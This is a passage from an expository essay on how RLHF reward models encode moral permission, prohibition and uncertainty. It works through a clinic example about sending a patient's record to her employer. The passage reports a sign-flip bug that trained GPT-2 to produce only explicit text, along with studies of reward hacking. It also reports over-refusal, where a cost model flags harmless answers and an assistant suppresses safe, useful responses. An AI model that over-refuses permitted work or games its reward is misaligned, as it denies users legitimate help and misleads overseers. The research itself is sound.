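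Reversal doesn't reliably turn a prohibition into an obligation either. Suppose a response D, with a score of −2.0, withholds the record but falsely tells the employer that the patient has a disease. Reversing the scores changes the assistant's target from A, the best response, to D, the worst. Neither response sends the record, so sending it is forbidden under both the original and the reversed scores.

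A programming error at OpenAI in 2019 showed what a reversed score does in training. Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The full training reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

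where ρ is the original model and the second term penalises text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model sought low scores while still writing natural English.

Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt a production line, would have allowed a labeller to stop the training.

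The bug turned the labellers' objection to explicit text into a preference for it, rather than into permission. If it had only removed the objection, the model would presumably have produced such text about as often as the original GPT-2 did. The method worked well with the correct sign. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

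### Cycles in pairwise models

A pairwise preference model avoids some of these limits because it takes both responses as input together. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret the model's output as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. They require the probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1. Apart from this requirement, the output for one pair does not constrain the output for another.

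They illustrate this freedom with three equally large groups of people and three responses. Each group has one firm preference and is evenly split on the other two pairs. Members of the first group always choose response 2 over response 1, members of the second choose 1 over 3, and members of the third choose 3 over 2. In the whole population, each of these preferences has a probability of (1 + ½ + ½) / 3, or two thirds. So people tend to prefer 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2.

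No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, a response preferred with probability two thirds must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three differences around the cycle would then sum to about 2.08, but score differences around any cycle must sum to zero. In general, a preference probability p implies a score difference equal to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if a chain of comparisons links all the responses and every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, matching scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

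A reward model that fits scores to such preferences gives the three responses equal scores when the groups are equal in size. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, response 1 scores slightly higher, and an assistant that maximises the score will produce only response 1. If that group is slightly larger, the assistant will produce only response 2. Munos and colleagues propose training towards a Nash equilibrium instead, which here is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. With equal groups, this mixture uses each response a third of the time, and it changes only gradually as the group sizes change.

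A mixture of this kind keeps several responses in use, as permission would, but it comes from disagreement between groups. Nobody in the example needs to have judged all three responses permissible. Silk's definitions don't help, because he assumes a transitive ordering with at least one best possibility. In a cycle, every response loses to another, so none is best. With no best possibilities, every act trivially occurs in all of them and in none of them, so it would count as both required and forbidden.

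Real votes show some signs of cycles. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He dropped ties, which made up 31% of the 57,477 contests, and pairs of models with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. He then measured how much of the variation in the log-odds came from cycles, which no set of scores can fit. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from the best-fitting scores. A share that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The misfit is small, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes also pool many prompts and people, and they rank language models rather than responses to one prompt, so they give little evidence about any person's moral judgements.

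A scalar model can put the wrong response first even when majority preferences form no cycle. In an example from Xing, about 60% of annotators choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit still puts B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Applying Silk's definitions to the fitted scores would make the act in B required, although most annotators preferred A to each alternative. The fit also depends on how often each pair appears in the data, which the developer decides.

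### Allowing ties

The models so far assume that every comparison has a winner. Statisticians have long had versions of Bradley-Terry with a third outcome, and two are in common use. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold α that a lead must overcome:

- P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α)
- P(B wins) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − α)
- P(tie) = the remaining probability

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains the threshold as the difference below which a judge cannot tell two responses apart. Davidson's 1970 model gives each outcome a weight and divides it by the sum of all three weights to get the outcome's probability. In the form used by *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the weights are exp(r(A)) for a win by A, exp(r(B)) for a win by B, and ν · exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) for a tie, where ν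 sets how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when their extra parameter rules out ties. The table shows what they predict when α and ν are both 1.

| A's lead over B | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.28 / 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.88 / 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.18 / 0.04 |

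Researchers have recently used these models in preference training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a Bradley-Terry model with ties to preference modelling, reported benefits, and called for human-labelled datasets that include ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) built both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into direct preference optimisation. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) had already extended the Davidson model to choices among more than two items, which would suit labels like those in the GPT-2 experiment.

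Tie labels let an annotator report that neither response is better, which a forced choice would hide. For a patient who has agreed to disclosure, ties between sending and declining would pull the two scores together, which is right if the annotator considers the responses equally good. However, in both models the probability of a tie depends only on how close the two scores are, and rises as they get closer. Ties would therefore pull the scores together in the same way if the annotator found the responses incomparable, or pressed "tie" because the consent form was missing.

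Allowing ties does not fix the zero point of the reward scale either. Rao and Kupper's formula uses only the difference between scores. In Davidson's, adding a constant c to both scores multiplies all three weights by exp(c), which cancels when the weights are converted to probabilities. Two equally serious breaches of confidence can therefore tie as easily as two equally good refusals.

### The small-improvement test in numbers

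Silk's small-improvement test, which separates a tie from incomparability, also applies to preference probabilities. Suppose an employee drives a bus, and her employer asks the clinic whether she is fit to work today. Response A protects her privacy by disclosing nothing. Response B protects passengers by saying that she should not drive. Response A+ is A with a helpful note on how the employer can arrange its own medical check. Annotators split evenly between A and B, 90% of them choose A+ over A, and they still split evenly between A+ and B.

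| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Bradley-Terry fitted to the first two lines | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| A+ over A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| A+ over B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

If A and B are evenly matched, Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores. For A+ to be preferred to A with probability 0.9, its score must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A+ then leads B by 2.2 as well, so the formula gives a probability of 0.9 that A+ is preferred to B, but annotators gave 0.5. The annotators' log-odds around the loop from A+ to A to B and back to A+ sum to 2.2, instead of the zero required by Xing's rule.

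The last column shows the best compromise when the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons. It matches none of the annotators' choices. It ranks A+ first, B second and A third, which turns an even split between A and B into a clear preference for B. The tie models can't match the original choices either, because if A and B have equal scores, each model has to predict the same chances of a win, a loss and a tie for A+ against B as for A+ against A.

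When A and B are closely matched responses and A+ is an improved version of A, a pairwise preference model can represent annotators' choices for all three pairs, because its output for A+ against B need not follow from its outputs for the other two. If the model has enough capacity, its training loss is lowest when each output matches those choices. A particular trained model may still not reproduce them, because it may generalise from other data as though each response had a score. A researcher can test this by recording the model's outputs for all three pairs.

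We could get nearly the same numbers even if no annotator found A and B incomparable. Every annotator might have a complete ranking, with half firmly ranking A+ above A and A above B, and the other half ranking B above both. An even split can also mean that annotators missed a relevant difference, so asking the same people more than once, and giving them time, would make the result easier to interpret.

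Two responses can also seem incomparable because a judge has a threshold for noticing differences. Suppose she scores A at 0, B at 0.6 and A+, an improved version of A, at 1.2, but cannot detect a gap smaller than 1. She will find A+ better than A but see no difference between B and either of them. If B is improved by the same 1.2, it scores 1.8, and she can easily tell it from A. More generally, if an improvement is large enough for her to notice on its own, adding it to whichever response already scores at least as high as the other must produce a noticeable lead. If neither improving A nor improving B settles the choice, a threshold on a single score cannot be the explanation. A thorough test should therefore improve each response in turn.

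### Distinctions inside the language model

One objection to this analysis is that it considers only the reward model's output. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of moral discussion, and it may well represent "not wrong" and "no verdict" differently inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers one way to examine a reward model's internal state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. The paper's reward model still outputs a single number, but researchers can trace that number back to a few features.

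*SparseRM* (2025) used features of this kind to predict preferences. For a test of truthfulness, it listed the ten most prominent features in one layer of Gemma-2-9b-it, an openly available language model, with their published descriptions. The descriptions include "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks", which suggests that the model represents something relevant to both halves of "not wrong". But "wrong" here means false rather than morally wrong, and separate features for negation and error do not show that the model applies "not" to the verdict rather than to the act. Zhao also cautions that a plausible label for a feature needs causal evidence, for example from changing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

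Information inside a network can also fail to reach its output. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that AI agents use to make decisions, not reward models. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect failed actions from the models' internal states. On descriptions of phone screens, the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. The models' output probabilities did not reliably reflect this evidence. The paper calls the difference a "decodability gap", and notes that successful probing does not show how a model uses the information. None of these three studies tests whether a reward model represents "not wrong" separately from "no verdict".

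Even a perfect internal distinction would have to pass through the score. Suppose a reward model internally marks whether a response is wrong, whether the act has been judged permissible, and whether the wording is polite, and then computes

score = −3 × wrong + 1 × judged permissible + 1 × polite

A curt response that does something permissible and a polite response whose moral status is unsettled both score 1. The reward model distinguishes the two internally, but the assistant is trained on the same number for both. Developers could use a probe's reading as a separate training signal, but the reward model would then have a second output.

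The internal distinction can still influence which response scores highest for each prompt, which partly answers the worry. The reward model can give the highest score to withholding the record when the patient has refused consent, to sending it when the clinic has promised it and the patient needs it sent, and to finding out whether the patient consented when the consent form is missing. An assistant trained on these scores could behave correctly in all three situations even though no score represents a verdict. Permission is harder to teach this way because no single response is characteristic of it. If the patient has agreed and either sending or declining would be acceptable, the two responses must score almost the same, and an assistant that always picks the higher-scoring one will act as if that response were required.

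## Labels that fix which scores are acceptable

Adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses, so comparisons alone can't establish the score at which responses become acceptable. Judgements of single responses can supply that boundary. If an annotator calls a reply to the employer harmful without comparing it to another response, the developer has evidence that its score should fall below the boundary.

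### The cost model of Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both safety labels and pairwise rankings. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary scalar reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a second scalar model, the cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

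Suppose annotators ranked response h as more harmful than response l. The cost model's loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(c(h) − c(l)) − log σ(s(h) · c(h)) − log σ(s(l) · c(l))

Here c is the cost, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which ranks h as more harmful than l. The other two terms use the labels, and each shrinks as the cost rises above zero for a harmful response or falls below zero for a harmless one.

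When the patient has refused consent, sending the record is harmful and declining is harmless. The table gives the loss for two sets of costs that differ only by a shift of 2.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of declining | 1 | −1 |
| Ranking term | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Label term for sending | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Label term for declining | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Total loss | 1.49 | 0.75 |

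The ranking term is the same in both columns, but the label terms favour the second, where one response's cost is above zero and the other's is below. If both responses had disclosed the record, the labels would have pushed both costs above zero, and the ranking term would still have ranked them.

Dai and colleagues also read the label terms as comparisons. They imagine a response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one.

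The experiments started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and included three rounds of data collection and training. On test data, the first round's cost model scored 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero, and the later ones scored about 85% correctly. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.5% after the third round, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harm when asked about each separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. These results come from a small 2023 model and matter now mainly because later researchers kept the design.

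### What a threshold expresses

If a cost above zero means that an act is wrong, a cost of zero or below means that it is not wrong. Every response receives exactly one of these verdicts, so they are contradictories, as outer negation requires.

Applying the threshold to both sending and declining recovers most of the verdicts on the clinic's record:

| Verdict | Cost of sending | Cost of declining |
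|---|---|---|
| Sharing is wrong | above zero | zero or below |
| Not sharing is wrong | zero or below | above zero |
| Sharing is optional | zero or below | zero or below |
| Sharing and not sharing are both wrong | above zero | above zero |

"Sharing is not wrong" covers the second and third rows. The fourth row describes the clinic that has made incompatible promises, a case that standard deontic logic excludes.

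The output can represent all four rows, but the training data may not include examples of them all. Dai and colleagues say that a model's refusal can count as safe even when it is unhelpful. If annotators label every refusal harmless, refusing always gets a cost below zero, and the cost model never learns that not sharing is wrong. To teach it this, developers would have to ask annotators about harmful omissions as well as harmful content.

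### Constraints and penalties

A boundary also lets developers separate permission from preference. They can discard every response with a cost score above zero and choose the most helpful of the rest. When the patient has agreed, both sending and declining remain, and the choice between them can depend on the clinic's instructions or the employer's needs.

The older alternative is to maximise helpfulness minus ν times cost, where ν is a fixed weight. Suppose the patient has refused consent. Declining has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −1, while sending has a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 2. With ν at 1, sending scores 4 and declining scores 2. With ν at 2, declining scores 3 and sending scores 2, but sending would score higher again if its helpfulness rose to 9. Whatever the weight, a prohibited response can still score highest if it is helpful enough.

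The penalty also distorts choices between permitted responses. Suppose the patient has agreed, sending has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of −0.5, and declining has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −2. With ν at 2, declining scores 5 and sending scores 4, because the formula favors costs further below the boundary. Both responses satisfy a constraint, which would therefore select sending as the more helpful one.

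Dai and colleagues first wrote their objective as a constraint on every response. Because reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that every possible response is safe, they relaxed the constraint to require only that the average cost not exceed a limit. The relaxed constraint permits some trade-offs, as a penalty does. If four replies in five have a cost of −1 and the fifth discloses a record at a cost of 4, the average is zero and the assistant satisfies a limit of zero.

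Training applies the constraint as a penalty whose weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the model complies. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the middle ones, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

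Several successors to Safe RLHF change how it limits average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that rare, severe harms are hidden by an average, so they compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They aim for lower costs at every level, from the mildest responses to the worst, and report less harmful responses than Safe RLHF at competitive helpfulness. But this standard is relative to the reference model, and an assistant that discloses records less often than a careless reference model may still disclose them. They also acknowledge that their training objective, which adds up the improvements across levels, does not by itself guarantee an improvement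 at every level. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed penalty weight but applies it only to the part of the cost score above the threshold, so permitted responses are ranked by helpfulness alone. The paper also applies this rule to each response in best-of-n sampling. If helpfulness scores differ by at most 10 and at least one candidate is below the threshold, a weight of 100 ensures that the chosen response exceeds the threshold by no more than 0.1, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any gain in helpfulness. A penalty can therefore come close to a constraint when scores are bounded and the weight is large enough. When no candidate is below the threshold,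 the rule still picks one, so the developer has to provide for a refusal or a human decision.

### Desirable responses and grades

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on responses that annotators have marked desirable or undesirable. It needs neither comparisons between responses nor a separate reward model. As in direct preference optimization, an implicit reward measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the original model. Training pushes this reward above a reference point for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. The reference point estimates the average implicit reward of the model's current responses, so it moves during training. It marks what is typical of the model, whereas the zero point in Safe RLHF marks where annotators begin to call responses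 harmful.

Labels can still record whether a response is acceptable, provided that annotators judged this. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that researchers often treat the chosen response in a pair as desirable when the annotator said only that it was better than the other. If both responses disclosed the record without consent, this would label one of the breaches as desirable.

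The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9, based on how likely the underlying language model is to produce that digit as its next word. Training on a pair raises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. If the chosen response is equally likely to get 7 or 8 and the rejected one 6 or 7, that probability is 0.75. Lowering all these grades by one leaves it at 0.75, so the comparison does not determine how high the grades should be.

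Additional labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" fix which scores are acceptable. Training ties them to grades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, so the model can rank two bad responses while keeping both at 3 or below. On a standard test set for reward models, the paper reports a calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 26.7% for the underlying language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% when the training included the quality labels. Accuracy on other tests improved less consistently. According to the paper, label noise may be the cause, since an AI system supplied most of the general-purpose labels, with only simple manual correction.

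These grades measure overall quality, including factual accuracy and instruction-following. A fluent disclosure of the record might be graded higher ("good") than a dull but harmless reply to the employer ("normal"). To get a moral boundary from such a model, developers would have to define the grades in moral terms, for example by reserving 1–3 for responses that wrong someone.

### Rejecting both responses

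Developers can also obtain a zero point from comparisons themselves by letting annotators reject every response. Rho and Lee give this outside option a score of zero. For two responses, their model predicts

- P(choose A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
- P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

with the corresponding formula for B. Each score is therefore the log-odds of choosing that response over rejecting both. If 60% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 30% reject both, A scores ln 2, or 0.69, and B scores ln(1/3), or −1.10. A is acceptable and B is not. Adding a constant to both scores would change the predicted share of rejections, so the data fix the level as well as the difference.

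A score of zero means that annotators shown only that response would accept it half the time. The boundary therefore depends on how often people accept a response in context, so a reply that 45% of them reject would pass. Rho and Lee let the standard vary with the prompt because a factual question may call for more precision than a request for a story.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier plus random noise in place of human annotators. Over 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable responses when best-of-n sampling used 1 candidate and 210 when it used 32. A zero point that suits a single response can therefore be too lenient for the best of many. They then drew the candidates in two batches of 16 and required a score of at least 0.60 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second. This reduced the errors to 63, with a small loss in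 average quality. The experiments did not test whether real annotators' moral rejections fit the formula.

Human-annotated datasets have used similar labels in different ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons, lets annotators answer that neither response is valid, but only for egregious failures. If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, annotators have to pick a winner. An earlier dataset in the series had the same option, and Rho and Lee report that its developers removed the examples with that label before training. Those examples could have been used to locate the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scores.

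In a human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for two equally good responses or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label does not distinguish an annotator who condemns both replies to the employer from one who cannot judge them without the missing consent form. *DPO Unchained* (2025) treats declining to choose between two options as a sign that they are incomparable, which differs from finding that both fall short of a minimum standard. An annotation form that separated these answers would need buttons for "equally good", "both unacceptable", "neither is better" and "I cannot tell".

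### Responses that nobody has judged

A threshold classifies every response that receives a score, including those no annotator has considered. Suppose the consent form is missing and the cost model gives sending the record a cost of −0.2, perhaps because the request resembles others where patients had agreed. The assistant would treat that score as permission. The threshold therefore does not distinguish von Wright's strong permission from his weak permission.

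Treating scores near zero as undecided would not fix this. A response with a cost of 0.1 may be one that annotators agree is mildly harmful, or one that divides them evenly. An unfamiliar response may also score far from zero. One possible remedy is to estimate the model's uncertainty separately.

Labels can record preferences that annotators do not have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who have no preference but answer because the task demands it. It suggests detecting such answers by checking whether they change when the annotator repeats the task, and recommends excluding them or giving them less weight. If a form offers only "safe" and "unsafe", an annotator who cannot decide has to give one of these unstable answers or skip the item.

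An obvious response is to add a middle class. Delphi, a model of everyday moral judgement that Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, classified acts as good, discretionary or bad. Its developers described the discretionary class as covering acts left to the individual's discretion. The label therefore means roughly that an act is optional, and it fits "sharing is not wrong" when sharing is not required either. Delphi had no class for undecided cases such as the missing consent form, so it had to place them in one of the three. An annotator or model that labelled them "discretionary" would be marking acts as permissible without knowing whether they were. The "good" class is also ambiguous, because it does not show whether omitting a good act would be wrong.

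### Permitted requests treated as prohibited

A misplaced boundary can make an assistant refuse requests it may properly answer, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest checks for this with 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but containing alarming words. Pandit and colleagues had human judges and the Safe RLHF cost model assess the same responses. Verdicts scored higher when they credited answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. On responses from the Safe RLHF assistant, the human verdicts scored 0.89 and the cost model's scored 0.07. On responses from the team's own assistant, the scores were 0.92 and 0.32.

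In another test, on 1,000 of the Safe RLHF assistant's responses, experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model had marked only 94 as safe, of which experts confirmed 86, so it had wrongly marked at least 628 safe responses as harmful. These numbers come from the developers of a rival method and concern a cost model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often today's assistants refuse. But they show that a boundary can be accurate on data like its training set, as Dai and colleagues' was, and fail on other data. Labels fix the level of the scores only on labelled prompts, and on other prompts the level depends on how the network generalises.

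Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons in the cost model's loss. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, one harmless response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second harmless response as more harmful. With five responses, they count ten comparisons and five labels, and the best cost for the second response is about 0.1, on the harmful side.

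This argument does not apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues printed, which repeats both label terms in every pair. The labels then count as often as the comparisons, and the best cost in the example is −0.45. More generally, if annotators never rank a harmless response as more harmful than a harmful one, the best cost for a harmless response is never above zero. Suppose the harmless response with the highest cost were above zero. In each pair, its label term would push the cost down with a slope of more than one half. A comparison with another harmless response could push it up with a slope of at most one half, and a comparison with a harmful response would also push it down. Lowering the cost would therefore reduce the loss. A network that cannot adjust each score independently may still give a harmless response a positive cost, but the comparisons do not require it to.

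Examples from Pandit and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the Safe RLHF cost model is sensitive to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. The model scored that response 0.80, on the unsafe side. In another, the response refuses to help obtain secret government data and calls social engineering (tricking people into giving access) dangerous and unethical. The model still scored it 0.70, also unsafe.

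Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on labels alone, using 2,500 examples that include harmless responses with sensitive vocabulary. It scored 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on safety labels reduced harm much less effectively than a model trained with their combined loss, so the choice of examples may matter as much as the choice of loss. The labelling rule also matters. Pandit and colleagues count any response with information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Even a model that learned this rule accurately would classify some answers to legitimate researchers as prohibited.

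Strict enforcement adds to the problem. When Pandit and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 30, all the assistant's responses to their test prompts met their safety threshold, but many had low helpfulness scores. They concluded that the assistant was suppressing responses that would have been safe and useful.

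## Telling "not wrong" from no verdict

Labels on single responses can establish which scores are acceptable, but not why a response scored near the middle of the scale. Annotators may have judged the act permissible, disagreed about it, overlooked something important or never considered anything like it. An assistant should act differently in each case.

### Four causes of one middling score

Suppose the clinic's developers ask ten annotators about a reply that sends an employee's record to her employer. Each annotator answers −1 if the assistant must not send it, 0 if it may either send it or decline, and +1 if it must send it. Different sets of ratings can average 0. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ratings.

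| Situation | Ratings | Score | Spread | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has agreed, and every annotator thinks sending is optional. | ten 0s | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Five annotators think privacy forbids sending, and five think a promise requires it. | five −1s, five +1s | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The annotators rated only replies about invoices, and the reward model's output for this request happens to be 0. | none | 0 | none | 0 |
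| The patient's refusal is on page four of the file, and every annotator missed it. | ten 0s | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A scalar reward model that predicts the average rating outputs 0 in every case. The spread of the ratings would identify the case where annotators disagreed, and the number of ratings would identify the request that nobody judged. But the ratings are the same whether the patient agreed or the annotators overlooked her refusal, even though sending is permissible in the first case and wrong in the second.

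Comparisons preserve even less of this distinction. If annotators have to choose between sending and declining, those who think both are fine may split evenly, just like those who disagree with each other. So may annotators who missed the refusal and chose the reply with the nicer tone. Repeating the question can identify annotators who have no preference, but not those who always pick the nicer tone.

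### Uncertainty from the reward model

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If their scores for a response differ widely, developers treat the score as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network and records how much the score changes. A Bayesian linear head calculates how tightly the training data constrain the score. All four methods take a prompt and a response and return a score with an estimate of its uncertainty.

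The Bayesian linear head shows most clearly what such an estimate measures. It describes each response by a list of numbers z, taken from a language model, and computes

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ d dᵀ

Here u is the uncertainty, d is the difference between the two responses in a training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the uncertainty before training. With a single feature, and with λ and every d equal to 1, u is 1 when there are no comparisons and 0.30 after ten. The annotators' choices don't appear in the formula, so u is 0.30 whether they split five to five or all agreed. The method can identify a request unlike any in the training data, but it can't distinguish agreement, disagreement and oversight.

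Ensembles should behave similarly. If every member learns from the same ten divided ratings, each should score the response near 0, and the ensemble will look certain. On an unfamiliar request, the members have no shared data to keep their scores close together. They may still give the same wrong score, because ensemble members can share failure modes, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work.

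The missing zero point can also make an ensemble look uncertain when its members agree on the comparison. Suppose three members score sending at −1, 2 and 5, and declining at 0, 3 and 6. Each prefers declining by 1, yet their scores for sending have a standard deviation of 3, only because their zero points differ. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that centres each pair of scores around zero, and warns that developers often leave this step out.

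No method in the comparison was consistently best. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and the two methods that leave the language model unchanged worked much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. For two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. These tests used general preference data, so they don't show how well the methods detect unfamiliar moral questions.

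### Distributions of ratings

Other reward models predict a range of ratings instead of an average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to output quantiles: the rating that 10% of ratings should fall below, the rating that 20% should fall below, and so on. The middle quantile serves as the score. They use held-out examples to decide how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain the true rating 90% of the time, and they treat a score as unreliable if its interval is wide.

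Pan and colleagues tested the intervals by measuring how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained among the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals.

| Dataset and rating | Pan and colleagues' method | Ensemble | Random half, no uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 54% | 40% | 36% |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 79% | 63% | 56% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 99% | 88% | 85% |

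With the clinic's ratings, such a model could identify the disagreement because its interval would have to stretch from −1 to +1 for the divided annotators but could have zero width for the other two sets of ten ratings. But a wide interval doesn't prove that annotators disagree. If each training response has only one rating, the interval can also be wide because the network represents some responses similarly even though they deserve different ratings.

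The method's proof that intervals are reliable for each response assumes that ratings cluster around a single peak, but an even split between "must" and "must not" produces two. The proofs also assume that new responses come from the same source as the held-out examples. A request unlike anything annotators have judged breaks that assumption, and Pan and colleagues warn that a severe shift during training could make the intervals less reliable. A narrow interval on such a request is therefore weak evidence that anyone has settled the matter.

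Some researchers estimate disagreement and unfamiliarity separately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one set of random variables for the ambiguity in human preferences and another for the model's uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures unfamiliarity by ensemble disagreement and inconsistency by the variation among annotators. When 10% to 30% noise was added to the annotations, the system kept safety violations near zero, while violations by the comparison systems rose steadily. But it combines both measurements into one reliability weight, which adjusts the reward during training. The assistant therefore receives the same discount whether annotators disagreed about a disclosure or never saw one like it, although the first case needs a decision from the clinic and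 the second needs more information.

### Counting the evidence

Counting observed choices is a more direct way to identify unjudged requests. A Beta distribution uses two numbers to represent beliefs about the probability that an annotator prefers sending to declining. Under Beta(1, 1), every probability is equally likely. Each observed choice adds 1 to one of the numbers, so ten evenly split choices give Beta(6, 6). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.14. The mean alone doesn't show whether ten people have judged the pair or nobody has.

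Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model with outputs of this kind. It takes a response and some example comparisons, and returns a utility and a confidence. For a pair of responses, the difference in utility determines the mean of a Beta distribution, as in Bradley-Terry, and the two confidences determine its concentration, which corresponds to the total count.

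The concentration reflects the number of example comparisons in the input, not the number of annotators. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the outputs are free to take any value, the loss on a labelled pair is lowest when the concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of example comparisons and λ sets the penalty for departing from Beta(1, 1). With λ at 0.1, that is 12 for one example and 82 for eight. The result is the same if ten annotators label the pair and split evenly, because each label brings its own penalty. A high confidence therefore doesn't show that anyone has judged the act in question.

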